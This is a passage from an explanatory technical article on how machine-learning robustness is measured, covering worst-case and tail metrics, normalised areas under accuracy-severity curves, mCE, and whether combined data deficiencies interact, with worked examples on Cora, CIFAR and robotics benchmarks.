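| CIFAR-10 | 10 | 40% | 0 to 20.70% | 37.39 to 44.28% |
| CIFAR-100 | 100 | 20% | 0 to 0.33% | 9.94 to 24.51% |
| CIFAR-100 | 100 | 40% | 0 for all | 6.30 to 17.74% |
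| Tiny ImageNet | 200 | 20% | 0 for all | 0.78 to 18.72% |
| Tiny ImageNet | 200 | 40% | 0 for all | 0.67 to 15.17% |

On CIFAR-10, worst-class recall separates the methods well, and BARGE is clearly ahead. On Tiny ImageNet it doesn't separate them at all. With 20% wrong labels, BARGE and the weakest method both have a worst-class recall of zero, although BARGE's average recall is 18.72% and the weakest method's is 0.78%, hardly better than the 0.5% that random guessing among 200 classes would get.

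Such zeros are unsurprising when the minimum covers 200 classes and the rarest has four training images, some of them possibly mislabelled. On CIFAR-100, a zero probably means that the model missed all 100 test images of some class. The one score above zero, 0.33%, is the average over three runs if the model got one image in 100 right in one run and none in the other two, so the zeros don't seem to come from tiny test classes.

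Akhtar and colleagues also report average recall over the rarest third of the classes, which is less likely to be zero. On Tiny ImageNet with 40% wrong labels, BARGE has the best average recall over all classes but the lowest of the eight methods over the rarest third, at 0.06%. The best method for the rare classes reaches 1.33%, which is still very low. But a user who cares about those classes would want to know that BARGE's lead comes from the others, which neither column of the table shows.

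### The worst subpopulation above a given size

Worst-group accuracy depends on someone having named the right groups. A model might do well for older patients in general and for each ethnic group in general, but badly for older patients of one ethnic group. Li, Namkoong and Xia (2024), in *Evaluating Model Performance Under Worst-case Subpopulations*, therefore consider every possible group above a minimum size. The user picks a set of attributes $Z$, such as age and ethnicity, and a size threshold $\alpha$. If $a(z)$ is the model's accuracy on people with attributes $z$, the worst-subpopulation accuracy is

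$$A_\alpha = \min_{Q \,\in\, \mathcal{Q}_\alpha} \mathbb{E}_{Z \sim Q}\,[a(Z)],$$

where $\mathcal{Q}_\alpha$ contains every subpopulation that makes up at least a share $\alpha$ of the whole. Li and colleagues define this for any measure of loss, and the formula above is the version for accuracy.

There are infinitely many such subpopulations, but no need to search through them. One can sort people by $a(z)$, starting with those the model serves worst, go down the list until it covers a share $\alpha$ of the population, and take the average. Suppose a model serves four kinds of patient:

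| Kind of patient | Share of all patients | Accuracy | Patients counted so far | Worst-subpopulation accuracy at that size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5% | 40% | 5% | 40% |
| B | 15% | 70% | 20% | 62.5% |
| C | 30% | 90% | 50% | 79% |
| D | 50% | 96% | 100% | 87.5% |

At $\alpha = 100\%$ the measure is ordinary accuracy, and it becomes stricter as $\alpha$ shrinks. The threshold is needed because, without it, the worst subpopulation could be a single person whom the model gets wrong.

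Li and colleagues suggest basing the threshold on the size of a group the user wants to protect. In a dataset of 4,788 patients on warfarin, a blood thinner, the smallest racial group among patients aged 50 or over makes up 5% of the total, so they use $\alpha = 5\%$. Alternatively, the user can fix an acceptable accuracy and ask how small a group can be before the guarantee fails, where smaller is better. In the invented example, a user who insists on 75% accuracy can rely on it for any group with at least 37% of the patients.

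The choice of attributes matters as much as the threshold. If $Z$ includes everything about a patient, along with the correct answer, the worst subpopulation consists of the model's mistakes. The model above is wrong for 12.5% of patients, so it would score 0% at any threshold up to 12.5%, and so would any other model with the same overall accuracy. Li and colleagues acknowledge that their measure can be too conservative.

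In practice nobody observes $a(z)$ directly, because a model makes only one prediction per patient, which is either right or wrong. Li and colleagues train a second model to estimate the expected loss from the attributes, and then correct for the errors this introduces. They compared four models that predict the right dose of warfarin. The loss on the worst 5% of patients was up to six times the average, but it was about the same for all four models, so the measure revealed a weakness but no reason to choose one model over another.

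Worst-subpopulation loss was more useful for choosing between four models that identify land use in satellite images. On images from before 2014, all four had an accuracy of about 60%, and a model called DenseNet IRM had the lowest average loss. But on the worst subpopulations of the same images, a model based on CLIP, a system trained on 400 million captioned pictures, had the lowest loss, and its lead grew as the subpopulations got smaller. On images from 2016 to 2018, the CLIP model was right 56% of the time, against 51 to 53% for the others. In Africa, where all four did worst, it was right 38% of the time, against 31 to 33%. Worst-subpopulation loss had therefore identified the most accurate model before any of the later images were available. This is encouraging, but it is a single choice among four models, and the CLIP model had far more varied training than the rest.

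Subbaswamy, Adams and Saria (2021), in *Evaluating Model Robustness and Stability to Dataset Shift*, offer a more targeted version, in which the user holds some attributes fixed. A hospital could ask how a diagnostic model would cope if doctors ordered a certain blood test less often, with the mix of patients unchanged. Without that restriction, the worst subpopulation might simply be older. (Their $\alpha$ runs the other way, so that 0.9 refers to the worst tenth of the data.)

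They also point out that the method can't assess situations that never occur in the data, which is an important limit when data are deficient in several ways at once. If a hospital's records sometimes lack blood tests and sometimes lack medication histories, but never both, then no subpopulation of its patients can show how the model performs when both are missing, and evaluators have to create that combination to test it.

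### Softer versions of the minimum

Worst-case accuracy is the lowest score across conditions, and that one score can be wrong for reasons unrelated to the model. In *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses*, Karmakar and Chatterjee (2026) gave small language models the same tasks in five formats. In the format that asked for step-by-step reasoning, accuracy on a multiple-choice test fell from 70–90% to 10–20%, mostly because the scoring program often failed to find the chosen answer in the longer responses. They left this format out when they measured the gap between each model's best and worst accuracy; otherwise, the worst accuracy would mostly have reflected the scoring error.

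There are two common ways to rely less on one score. Sort the accuracies in all $M$ conditions from lowest to highest, $a_{(1)} \le a_{(2)} \le \dots \le a_{(M)}$. A *low quantile* is the score at a chosen place near the bottom of the list, such as $a_{(\lceil 0.1M \rceil)}$ for the 10% quantile. The *conditional value at risk*, a term from finance, is the mean of the worst scores up to that place:

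$$A_{\text{tail}} = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m} a_{(j)}.$$

Worst-subpopulation accuracy is the same calculation with people in place of conditions. For the GCN on Cora, the figures are:

| Measure | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Worst condition | 27.41% |
| Mean of the worst 9 conditions | 31.79% |
| 10% quantile (ninth-lowest condition) | 34.81% |
| Mean of the worst 27 conditions | 37.92% |
| Mean of all 81 conditions | 58.72% |

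A quantile does not show how low the values below it are. If the GCN's accuracy in the eight worst conditions fell to zero, the 10% quantile would still be 34.81%, while the mean of the worst nine would drop to 3.87%. The tail mean is therefore the better choice for a user who fears a collapse. Li and colleagues also describe blends of a tail mean and an ordinary mean, for users who care about both.

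These figures treat all 81 conditions as equally likely, which few users would accept. The tail mean can use realistic weights instead. In the earlier example, where each deficiency affects one dataset in ten, the GCN's ordinary mean is nearly the same whether the deficiencies occur independently or all together. But its mean accuracy on the worst tenth of datasets is 63.9% if the deficiencies occur independently and 42.0% if they occur together.

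## How is the area under an accuracy curve computed and normalised?

The mean and minimum accuracy over a test grid are calculated without using the severity of each condition. Because severity is a quantity, researchers can also plot a model's accuracy against it. This *accuracy-severity curve* shows how quickly accuracy falls as severity increases, and the area under it summarises the curve in one number.

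With an area, researchers don't have to compare models at a single severity, a choice that can decide the ranking. Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Frontiers*, tested image classifiers under deliberate attack, where severity is the largest change an attacker may make to an image. Standard rankings fix this limit at one value. When the researchers varied it, 17 of their 20 CIFAR-10 models moved at least five places in the ranking under one common measure of the size of a change. The models' curves can cross, so the best model against small changes isn't always the best against large ones. The area still depends on the range of severities, their units, and what the researchers divide it by.

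### The trapezoidal rule

Researchers measure accuracy at only a few severities and join the points with straight lines. Each strip between two neighbouring severities is then a trapezium, whose area is its width times the average of its two heights. For severities $s_0 < s_1 < \dots < s_m$ with accuracies $a_0, a_1, \dots, a_m$,

$$\text{area} = \sum_{j=0}^{m-1} \frac{a_j + a_{j+1}}{2}\,(s_{j+1} - s_j), \qquad \text{normalised area} = \frac{\text{area}}{s_m - s_0}.$$

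When links are the only thing missing from Cora, the GCN's accuracy is 87.98% with none removed, 82.77% with half removed and 70.28% with 90% removed. The area is

$$\frac{87.98 + 82.77}{2} \times 0.5 \;+\; \frac{82.77 + 70.28}{2} \times 0.4 \;=\; 73.30,$$

and dividing by the range of 0.9 gives 81.44%. The same steps work for the other three deficiencies:

| Deficiency | Severities | Accuracies (%) | Area | Normalised area |
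|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missing links | 0, 0.5, 0.9 | 87.98, 82.77, 70.28 | 73.30 | 81.44% |
| Missing features | 0, 0.5, 0.9 | 87.98, 86.51, 84.29 | 77.78 | 86.43% |
| Missing papers | 0, 0.5, 0.9 | 87.98, 80.30, 63.33 | 70.80 | 78.66% |
| Scarce labels | 0, 0.33, 0.66 | 87.98, 87.06, 84.44 | 57.18 | 86.64% |

The four normalised areas average 83.29%, which is the "Norm-AUC" of 0.833 that Wang and colleagues published for the GCN. Scarce labels harm the GCN least, but they have the smallest raw area because their severities stop at 0.66. Dividing each area by its range of severities corrects for this.

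### The area as a weighted average

If we collect the terms in the formula, the normalised area turns out to be a weighted average of the measured accuracies. With $R = s_m - s_0$, the weights are

$$w_0 = \frac{s_1 - s_0}{2R}, \qquad w_j = \frac{s_{j+1} - s_{j-1}}{2R}, \qquad w_m = \frac{s_m - s_{m-1}}{2R}.$$

A level at either end usually counts for less than one in the middle, because it borders one strip instead of two. With three levels, the middle one always gets half the weight. At severities of 0, 0.5 and 0.9, the weights are about 0.28, 0.50 and 0.22. A plain mean would give each level 0.33, so the area gives the most severe level a third less weight.

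The published score then averages four such areas, which gives the severe conditions even less weight. The GCN's accuracy with 90% of the papers missing has a weight of only 1/18 in its Norm-AUC. If the GCN had got every paper wrong in that condition, instead of getting 63.33% right, its Norm-AUC would have dropped from 0.833 to 0.798.

In practice, the Norm-AUC adds little information beyond the mean. For all 14 methods in the summary table, it is within two points of the "Avg Acc". Like the mean, it leaves out every compound condition.

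Two very different curves can have the same area, as these invented accuracies show:

| Severity | 0 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.8 | Plain mean | Normalised area |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steady decline | 90% | 85% | 80% | 75% | 70% | 80% | 80% |
| Late collapse | 90% | 88% | 87% | 85% | 30% | 76% | 80% |

The first curve is a straight line that slopes gently down, while the second is almost flat until it drops sharply at the right-hand edge. The second model gains 20 points in total over the three middle levels and loses 40 at the end, but each middle level has twice the weight of the end, so the gain and loss cancel and the two areas are equal. The plain mean differs slightly between the two models.

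Real results can also give differently shaped curves almost the same area. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary Success*, tested programs that control robot arms on tasks such as gripping a mug by its handle. They moved the camera or changed the lighting at three levels of severity, and summarised the results as an *area under the success curve*. They write that this area "captures both the magnitude and the profile of degradation", but it captures the profile only loosely. With the camera in its normal position and then at the three levels, a program called ACT succeeded at toggling switches in 63, 60, 49 and 11% of trials. Another, called π0.5, succeeded at a pressing task in 68, 47, 49 and 31%. The areas are 48.67% for ACT and 48.50% for π0.5, although π0.5 succeeded nearly three times as often as ACT at the highest level.

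Published areas are worth recomputing where possible, because several of those in this study are actually plain means of the four success rates. For gripping with a moved camera, the published scores are 14.50% for a program called OpenVLA-OFT, computed as a plain mean, and 14.17% for its predecessor, OpenVLA, computed with the trapezoidal rule. The trapezoidal rule gives 13.17% for OpenVLA-OFT and 14.17% for OpenVLA, and a plain mean gives 14.50% and 15.00%. OpenVLA scores higher under either method and is behind in the published scores only because they mix the two.

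The straight lines between the points are also guesses, because nobody measured the GCN's accuracy with, for example, 70% of the papers missing. If we assume only that accuracy never rises as more papers go missing, the normalised area under that curve could be anywhere from 72.8% to 84.6%. For all four curves together, the range is 0.803 to 0.863, and the Norm-AUCs of 11 of the 14 methods in the summary table fall inside it. The ranking is probably more reliable than this range suggests, because the methods' curves are likely to bend in similar places. But a gap of 0.002 between two methods, like the one between the GCN and DropMessage, means very little when each curve has only three points.

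### What to divide by

Dividing by the range turns the area into an average accuracy. Many researchers go further, so that they can compare models that start from different levels or kinds of damage that differ in difficulty. The choice makes a large difference, as the GCN's four curves show:

| Normalisation | Calculation | Score |
|---|---|---|
| None (mean of the four raw areas) | | 0.698 |
| Severity range | | 0.833 |
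| Range and the model's own clean accuracy | 0.833 / 0.880 | 0.947 |
| Range, counting only accuracy above constant guessing | (0.833 − 0.30) / (1 − 0.30) | 0.761 |
| Range, counting only accuracy above guessing, as a share of the clean model's | (0.833 − 0.30) / (0.880 − 0.30) | 0.919 |

Normalising by **the model's own clean accuracy** gives the average share of its original accuracy that a model keeps, or its average retention ratio. A mediocre model can have a very high ratio, so this measure can rank models quite differently from the plain area. The ratio can also exceed 1. RS-GNN, an alternative to the GCN, scores 1.03 because it becomes more accurate with fewer labels.

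In *ARB4WM*, Zhang, Tan and colleagues (2026) studied agents that control simulated robots from camera images, with the help of a learned model of how the scene will change. An attacker alters the images, and the researchers plot each agent's score against the attack's severity, meaning how much alteration is permitted. They divide the area under this curve by the range of severities times 1,000 for one set of tasks, and times 1 for another set, where the scores are success rates. They call the result "clean-normalized" because agents differ in how well they perform without an attack, although the divisor is the same for every agent.

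On the first set, an agent called Dreamer averaged 943 without any attack, and one called Dreamer-Pro averaged 859. If the attacks had no effect, Dreamer would score 0.943 and Dreamer-Pro 0.859, so Dreamer could lose almost 9% of its performance and still tie with a Dreamer-Pro that had lost nothing. The score is a sensible measure of how well an agent performs under attack, but despite what its name suggests, it doesn't correct for the agent's starting level.

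**The best curve among the models tested.** Scionis and colleagues divide by the area of an imaginary ideal model. For each test image, they estimate the smallest change $d_i$ that makes a model get it wrong, with $d_i = 0$ if the model is wrong already. Each image therefore adds a strip of height $1/N$ and width $d_i$ to the area under the curve, so the area is simply the average of the $d_i$. The ideal model has, for every image, the largest $d_i$ that any of the tested models achieved. The score of a model $f$ is

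$$\frac{\sum_i d_i(f)}{\sum_i \max_g d_i(g)},$$

where $g$ runs over all the tested models. A score of 1 would mean that no other model withstood a larger change on any image. The drawback, which the researchers acknowledge, is that the score depends on the other models. If someone adds a very robust model to the comparison, everyone else's score can fall although their own curves are the same as before.

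**A reference model's errors.** Some kinds of damage are much harder to cope with than others. Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, proposed an influential way to adjust for this. Their test set, ImageNet-C, contains photographs with 15 kinds of corruption, such as fog, blur and JPEG compression, at five strengths each. For every kind $c$, they add up a model's error rates $E_{s,c}$ over the five strengths and divide by the total for AlexNet, a classifier from 2012:

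$$\text{CE}_c = \frac{\sum_{s=1}^{5} E_{s,c}}{\sum_{s=1}^{5} E^{\text{AlexNet}}_{s,c}}.$$

The average over the 15 kinds is the *mean corruption error* (mCE), and lower is better. It gives the five strengths equal weight and leaves out clean images, so it is closer to a plain mean than to a trapezoidal area. ResNet-50, a later and more accurate classifier, had an mCE of 76.7%.

This division gives more weight to the corruptions that AlexNet handled well. Suppose AlexNet had an error rate of 40% on over-bright photographs and 80% on foggy ones. One extra point of error on the bright photographs would raise a model's mCE twice as much as one on the foggy photographs. Hendrycks and Dietterich note that any baseline could replace AlexNet, even one that is always wrong, which would make the mCE an ordinary average error.

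*CEB Improves Model Robustness* (2020) reports both the mCE and the ordinary average. It takes AlexNet's error rates and the recipe for the corrupted images from the same earlier paper. This is sensible because researchers have prepared these images in slightly different ways, and dividing an error rate from one version by AlexNet's error rate from another would partly reflect the difference between the two versions.

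The mCE doesn't separate a model's robustness from its general accuracy. ResNet-50 made about 77% as many errors as AlexNet on corrupted images, but only 55% as many on clean ones (23.9% against 43.5%). Hendrycks and Dietterich therefore also define a relative mCE, which subtracts each model's clean error from its corrupted errors before dividing. By that measure, the newer classifiers were no more robust than AlexNet, and possibly a little less, because they made fewer errors on corrupted images mainly by making fewer errors in general.

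The area under an accuracy curve includes accuracy that a model could get by guessing. If guessing achieves accuracy $g$, rescaling a normalised area $A$ to $(A - g)/(1 - g)$ corrects for this, giving 0 for a guesser and 1 for a perfect model. The correction is most useful for comparing datasets with different numbers of classes. The GCN has a Norm-AUC of 0.85 on PubMed, a graph of medical papers in three classes, and 0.833 on Cora, which has seven. Random guessing would get 1/3 on PubMed and 1/7 on Cora. The corrected scores are about 0.78 and 0.81, so the GCN now does better on Cora.

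The right value of $g$ is debatable, however. Always guessing Cora's largest subject area is right about 30% of the time, and setting $g$ to that figure lowers the Cora score from 0.81 to 0.76. This baseline is tougher and usually fairer, since a failing classifier often drifts towards predicting the most common class.

### The severity scale

Dividing the area by the range of severity keeps the score the same whether researchers record severity as a percentage or a fraction, or as the share of papers with labels instead of the share of labels lost. But a change that stretches one part of the scale more than another changes the score.

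For the GCN with missing papers, one could reasonably measure severity by how many times the graph has halved in size, instead of by the share of papers removed. Removing half the papers is then a severity of 1, and removing 90% is a severity of about 3.3. Changing the scale this way raises the weight of the most damaged level from 0.22 to 0.35 and lowers the normalised area from 78.7% to 75.5%, although the GCN's predictions are the same. The share removed is easier to understand, but halvings may better reflect how much harder learning becomes as data run out.

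Xu and colleagues treat their severity levels, numbered 0 to 3, as equally spaced. But the camera turns by up to 3, 6 and 12 degrees at levels 1, 2 and 3, so the last step is twice as large as the others. On the gripping task, the trapezoidal area with equal spacing is 41.8% for ACT and 37.5% for DP3, a program that works from three-dimensional scans. Spacing the levels by angle lowers the scores to 40.0% and 32.0%, which widens ACT's lead from about four points to eight.

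The upper end of the range matters at least as much. If Wang and colleagues had stopped at the first damaged level of each deficiency, the GCN's Norm-AUC would have been 0.861 instead of 0.833, which is higher than any of the 14 methods scored over the full range. A method can look more robust than its rivals simply because its designers tested it on milder damage, so areas from two studies are comparable only if the ranges match.

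For attacks, Scionis and colleagues set the same upper limit for every model, at the point where even a hypothetical ideal model gets every image wrong. Missing data have no such natural end point, because accuracy usually levels off near chance instead of reaching zero. Extending the range into that flat region would mostly add area that comes from guessing.

Several deficiencies are even harder to put on a single scale. Wang and colleagues plot accuracy against the sum of the four severities, but accuracy doesn't always fall as that sum rises. The GCN's average accuracy, for example, is 61.12% at a sum of 1.56 and 70.62% at 1.66.

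One could still compute an area under this curve, and for the GCN it is about 0.60. But the weights would depend on how the totals happen to be spaced. Six conditions share the total of 1.73 and together would get 2.1% of the weight, because other totals lie close on either side. The highest total, 3.36, covers a single condition and would get 4.9%, because the nearest total is far away.

### From an area to a volume

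A better approach is to keep the four severities apart. With one deficiency, accuracy is a curve above a line. With two, it is a surface above a rectangle, and the area becomes a volume. With four, the conditions fill a four-dimensional box, which is impossible to picture but easy to calculate with. Each condition's weight is the product of its four trapezoidal weights:

$$V = \sum_{i,j,k,l} w^{\text{papers}}_i\, w^{\text{links}}_j\, w^{\text{features}}_k\, w^{\text{labels}}_l\; a_{ijkl}.$$

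The three weights are 0.28, 0.50 and 0.22 for each of papers, links and features, and 0.25, 0.50 and 0.25 for labels. Each set adds up to 1, so $V$ is already normalised by the ranges. Wang and colleagues don't report this volume, but calculating it from their 81 accuracies gives 62.4% for the GCN.

This is almost 21 points below the published Norm-AUC of 83.3%, although both numbers come from the same experiment and the same trapezoidal rule. The published score is an average along the four edges of the box that meet at the undamaged graph. The volume also covers the interior, where all four deficiencies are present.

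The volume estimates the GCN's average accuracy if the four severities were independent and uniformly distributed over their ranges. Half of the graphs would then lack more than 45% of their papers, and nearly all would have some damage of every kind. The volume is therefore too pessimistic as a forecast of everyday performance, as is the plain mean of the grid.

Like the area, the volume gives too little weight to the extremes, and multiplying the weights makes this worse. The condition with every deficiency at its middle level, where the GCN scores 66.82%, has a weight of 1/16, five times its weight in the plain mean of the grid. The condition with every deficiency at full strength has a weight of only 0.27%, compared with 1.23% in the plain mean. If the GCN's accuracy there had been zero instead of 27.41%, the volume would have fallen by less than 0.1 percentage points.

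## Do deficiencies do more damage together than apart?

The GCN does much worse with several deficiencies than with one, which is unsurprising by itself. If missing links lower a model's accuracy by 10 points and missing features lower it by 5, both together might well lower it by 15. A drop of 30 points would be more worrying. Such an *interaction* would mean that testing one deficiency at a time, however thoroughly, can't show how well a model performs with both.

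To look for an interaction, one can predict the combined accuracy from the separate scores and compare the prediction with the measured result.

### Adding losses and multiplying ratios

Let $a_0$ be a model's clean accuracy, and $a_A$ and $a_B$ its accuracy under each of two deficiencies alone. The simplest prediction adds the two losses:

$$\hat{a}_{\text{add}} = a_0 - (a_0 - a_A) - (a_0 - a_B) = a_A + a_B - a_0.$$

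The alternative multiplies the two retention ratios:

$$\hat{a}_{\text{mult}} = a_0 \cdot \frac{a_A}{a_0} \cdot \frac{a_B}{a_0} = \frac{a_A\, a_B}{a_0}.$$

*Using the Overlapping Score to Improve Corruption Benchmarks* (2021) calls the retention ratio a "robustness score". *BRUCE* (2026), a test of models that answer scientific questions about images, uses 1 minus the ratio and calls it "Predictive Degradation".

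If losses add, each deficiency lowers accuracy by the same number of points whatever else is wrong with the data. If they multiply, each removes the same share of the remaining accuracy, so the predicted combined damage is smaller. The two predictions differ by $(a_0 - a_A)(a_0 - a_B)/a_0$, where $a_0$ is accuracy without either deficiency and $a_A$ and $a_B$ are accuracy under each alone. This difference is negligible for small losses but not for large ones. Suppose a model falls from 90% to 60% under either deficiency alone. Addition predicts 30% under both, and multiplication predicts 40%. A measured accuracy of 35% would be better than the additive prediction but worse than the multiplicative one. The case for an interaction is much stronger when the result is above or below both predictions.

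The predictions also correspond to different patterns of errors on individual examples. Suppose that damage never corrects a mistake, and that the model fails on an example under both deficiencies together only if it fails under at least one of them alone. If the two deficiencies cause errors on different examples, the losses add up. If they cause errors independently, the ratios multiply. If one deficiency causes errors only on examples where the other does too, the combined loss is the larger of the two. The combined loss cannot exceed the sum in any of these cases, so a loss greater than the sum means that the model fails on some examples that it gets right under either deficiency alone.

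Wang and colleagues report "amplified performance degradation" under compound deficiencies. Part of their argument is that the combined impact "exceeds what any single deficiency would cause in isolation", but this would also be true if the combined loss were equal to the sum of the separate losses, or even somewhat smaller. They also point out that accuracy falls more steeply when several deficiencies are severe. This is better evidence of amplification, although their curve averages over different mixtures of deficiencies at each total severity.

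### The GCN's combined losses

They don't calculate either prediction, but both can be calculated from the accuracies in their grid. In the table below, each deficiency is at its highest level, with 90% of the papers, same-area links or features removed, or only 20% of the papers labeled. A negative number in the last column means the combination did more damage than addition predicts.

| Deficiencies | Predicted by addition | Predicted by multiplication | Measured | Measured minus addition |
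|---|---|---|---|---|
| Links and features | 66.59% | 67.33% | 43.36% | −23.23 |
| Papers and features | 59.64% | 60.67% | 41.85% | −17.79 |
| Papers and labels | 59.79% | 60.78% | 44.07% | −15.72 |
| Features and labels | 80.75% | 80.90% | 76.23% | −4.52 |
| Links and labels | 66.74% | 67.45% | 63.07% | −3.67 |
| Papers and links | 45.63% | 50.59% | 60.37% | +14.74 |
| All four | 38.40% | 46.52% | 27.41% | −10.99 |

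Five of the six pairs do more damage than either prediction implies, and missing papers and links together do much less. Scores with 90% of the papers missing are noisy, with a spread between runs of about 6 points for missing papers alone and 7.5 for missing papers and links. If these spreads are standard deviations over five runs, the gap of +14.74 for papers and links has a standard error of about 4.5, so it is probably real. The gap for links and labels is the least certain, at about two standard errors.

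Accuracy is below the additive prediction in 63 of the 72 compound conditions. In eight of the nine exceptions, papers and links are missing but the features are complete.

The interactions explain only part of the gap between the GCN's published average of 82.58% and its mean of 58.72% over the grid. If the separate losses had added up in every condition, the grid's mean would have been 66.36%. So about 16 of the 24 points come from having several deficiencies at once, and about 8 from the way they interact. A reader with only the nine scores without compound damage could have calculated the 66.36%, which is much closer to the grid's mean than the published average is.

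### Why missing features cost more without links

The largest interaction between two deficiencies, the one between links and features, builds up gradually. These are the GCN's accuracies with no papers removed and labels for 60% of them:

| Links removed | No features removed | 50% removed | 90% removed | Cost of losing 90% of features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87.98% | 86.51% | 84.29% | 3.69 points |
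| 50% | 82.77% | 79.85% | 72.24% | 10.53 points |
| 90% | 70.28% | 59.78% | 43.36% | 26.92 points |

With half of each missing, the measured accuracy of 79.85% is within 1.5 points of the additive prediction of 81.30%, a difference no larger than the noise. With 90% of each missing, the gap is 23 points. Researchers who tested only up to 50% could reasonably have concluded that the two deficiencies don't interact.

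The likely explanation is that links and features can substitute for each other, because pooling compensates for a paper's missing words with words from its neighbours. *Learning Strong Graph Neural Networks with Weak Information* (Liu, Lee and colleagues, 2023) calls this "propagate to complete".

On Cora, the average paper contains about 18 of the 1,433 words used as features. Removing 90% of the features leaves it with about two. But it also has about four neighbours with surviving words of their own, and the GCN can draw on more distant papers too. If links are also removed, the model has to classify many papers from a couple of words. The remaining links may even mislead it, because only links within a subject area were cut, so a larger share of the rest lead to papers in other areas.

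Missing features may also lower accuracy so little because nearly all the deleted entries are zeros, as Ferrini and colleagues pointed out. This probably contributes, but it can't be the full explanation, because deleting the same entries lowers accuracy by 3.69 points with the links in place and by 26.92 points without most of them. The deleted entries must therefore have held useful information, which the GCN could recover from neighbouring papers as long as it had the links.

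Results for other methods also fit the explanation. Wang and colleagues publish most of these only as averages by total severity, but three of the totals are easy to interpret. A total of 0.90 averages the three conditions in which 90% of the papers, links or features are missing. A total of 1.80 averages the three pairs of these, and 2.70 is the single condition with all three. Addition can therefore predict the last two from the first:

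| Method | Clean | One missing | Two missing: predicted | Two missing: measured | Three missing: predicted | Three missing: measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCN | 88.0% | 72.6% | 57.3% | 48.5% | 41.9% | 33.3% |
| Feature Propagation | 88.2% | 74.7% | 61.3% | 43.4% | 47.9% | 35.5% |
| RoGRAD | 89.4% | 78.8% | 68.2% | 65.4% | 57.6% | 53.3% |
| Qwen embeddings | 87.7% | 79.9% | 72.2% | 74.5% | 64.4% | 71.1% |
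| Mistral embeddings | 87.9% | 80.4% | 72.9% | 76.0% | 65.4% | 74.8% |

Feature Propagation fills in missing features from a paper's neighbours, so it depends on links even more than the plain GCN. With two kinds of data missing, it falls 18 points short of the prediction, twice as far as the GCN. The last two methods replace the word features with *embeddings*, long lists of numbers in which a language model (Qwen or Mistral) encodes a paper's text. They do better than addition predicts. An embedding spreads a paper's meaning over many numbers, so a tenth of them may well be enough to classify the paper without help from its neighbours. If so, the model is never short of both features and links, even with 90% of the features removed.

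These averages include the pair of papers and links, which did unexpectedly little damage to the GCN, so they can't isolate the interaction between links and features. A cleaner test would be to take a classifier that ignores links and train it on the same damaged features. If the explanation is right, losing features should hurt that classifier badly from the start.

### When two deficiencies remove the same thing

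Removing papers also removes links, because a link needs a paper at both ends. If a random 10% of the papers remain, only about 1% of the links do, or roughly 53 of Cora's 5,278. These can connect at most 106 of the 271 remaining papers, so at least 165 have no links. Cutting 90% of the same-area links then lowers the GCN's accuracy only from 63.33% to 60.37%, which is well within the noise, whereas the same cut on the full graph lowers it by 17.7 points. Adding the separate losses from removing papers and cutting links therefore counts the damage from lost links twice.

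This also helps to explain why missing papers and missing features do so much damage together. With 90% of the papers gone, the GCN has already lost most of its links, and removing 90% of the features lowers its accuracy by 21.5 points. This is close to the 26.9-point drop from removing the same share of features when 90% of the same-area links are missing.

Missing papers and scarce labels also overlap, but here the overlap makes the damage worse. The undamaged graph has about 1,625 labelled papers. Cutting the labels by two thirds leaves about 542, and the GCN loses only 3.5 points. Removing 90% of the papers leaves about 163 labelled ones. Cutting those labels by two thirds leaves 54, or fewer than eight per subject area, and the GCN loses a further 19.3 points. The same proportional cut does more damage in the smaller graph because it leaves the model too few examples to learn well.

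Liu and colleagues note that pooling spreads the influence of a labelled node to the unlabelled nodes around it, so scarce labels could also interact with missing links. On Cora, though, that interaction is the smallest of the six.

### The floor

An accuracy close to what guessing would achieve has little room to fall further. When 90% of the links and features are missing and only 20% of the papers have labels, the GCN's accuracy is 35.08%, compared with about 30% for always guessing the same class. Removing half the papers as well leaves it at 35.26%, although the same removal lowers accuracy by 7.7 points on the undamaged graph. Accuracy holds steady because the GCN was already doing little better than guessing, not because the missing papers are harmless.

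This *floor effect* hides interactions in the worst conditions. With all four deficiencies at full strength, adding their separate effects gives a predicted accuracy of 38.40%, only about 8 points above constant guessing. The measured shortfall of 11 points is therefore about as large as it could be, so it is a poor measure of how strongly the four deficiencies interact. Applying the six pairwise gaps to the additive prediction would give an impossible accuracy of −11.8%.

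One partial remedy is to count only accuracy above guessing. If guessing achieves $g$, the multiplicative prediction becomes

$$\hat{a} = g + (a_0 - g)\prod_{d} \frac{a_d - g}{a_0 - g},$$

where $a_d$ is the accuracy under deficiency $d$ alone. With $g$ at 30%, this predicts 67.7% for links and features, 53.2% for papers and links, and 50.4% for all four. The conclusions about the GCN stay the same, and the shortfall for all four grows to 23 points. The formula keeps the prediction above the floor, but it can't recover differences between models that have all sunk to it.

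Floors also complicate comparisons between tasks. *GRAPE-Bench* (2026) tests 23 models on questions about clean and corrupted videos. Accuracy fell most on the most basic questions for 11 of the 12 corruptions, and least on the third-level questions for all 12. This does not necessarily mean that the basic questions are more sensitive to corruption. The models did worse on the third level even with clean videos, and the paper warns that this may have left less room for accuracy to fall.

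### Damaged sound and damaged pictures

A different kind of substitution is possible when a model receives both sound and pictures. In *RobustA*, AlMarri, Liaqat and colleagues (2025) tested systems that look for violence and other abnormal events in videos. They trained the systems on clean videos and damaged only the test videos, with eight kinds each of visual and audio corruption.

They scored the systems by *average precision*, which is high if a system gives the abnormal moments higher scores than the normal ones. This isn't accuracy, but the same predictions can be applied to it. An existing system called XDVioDet scored 78.36% on clean videos. Three of the tests damaged both the picture and the sound of every test video:

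| Picture and sound | Picture only | Sound only | Predicted by addition | Predicted by multiplication | Measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Motion blur and babble | 69.46% | 68.21% | 59.31% | 60.46% | 54.66% |
| Brightness and random dropout | 73.76% | 63.53% | 58.93% | 59.80% | 54.19% |
| Bit errors and high-frequency noise | 65.55% | 65.56% | 52.75% | 54.84% | 45.50% |

The combined damage exceeds the additive prediction by 5 to 7 points each time. AlMarri and colleagues' own system gives less weight to a picture or soundtrack that appears corrupted. It scored higher than XDVioDet in all three tests, but its scores were also 4 to 6 points below the additive predictions. The interactions are consistent but much smaller than the GCN's largest ones. AlMarri and colleagues do not report how much scores varied between runs, so it is hard to tell how much of these gaps could be due to chance.

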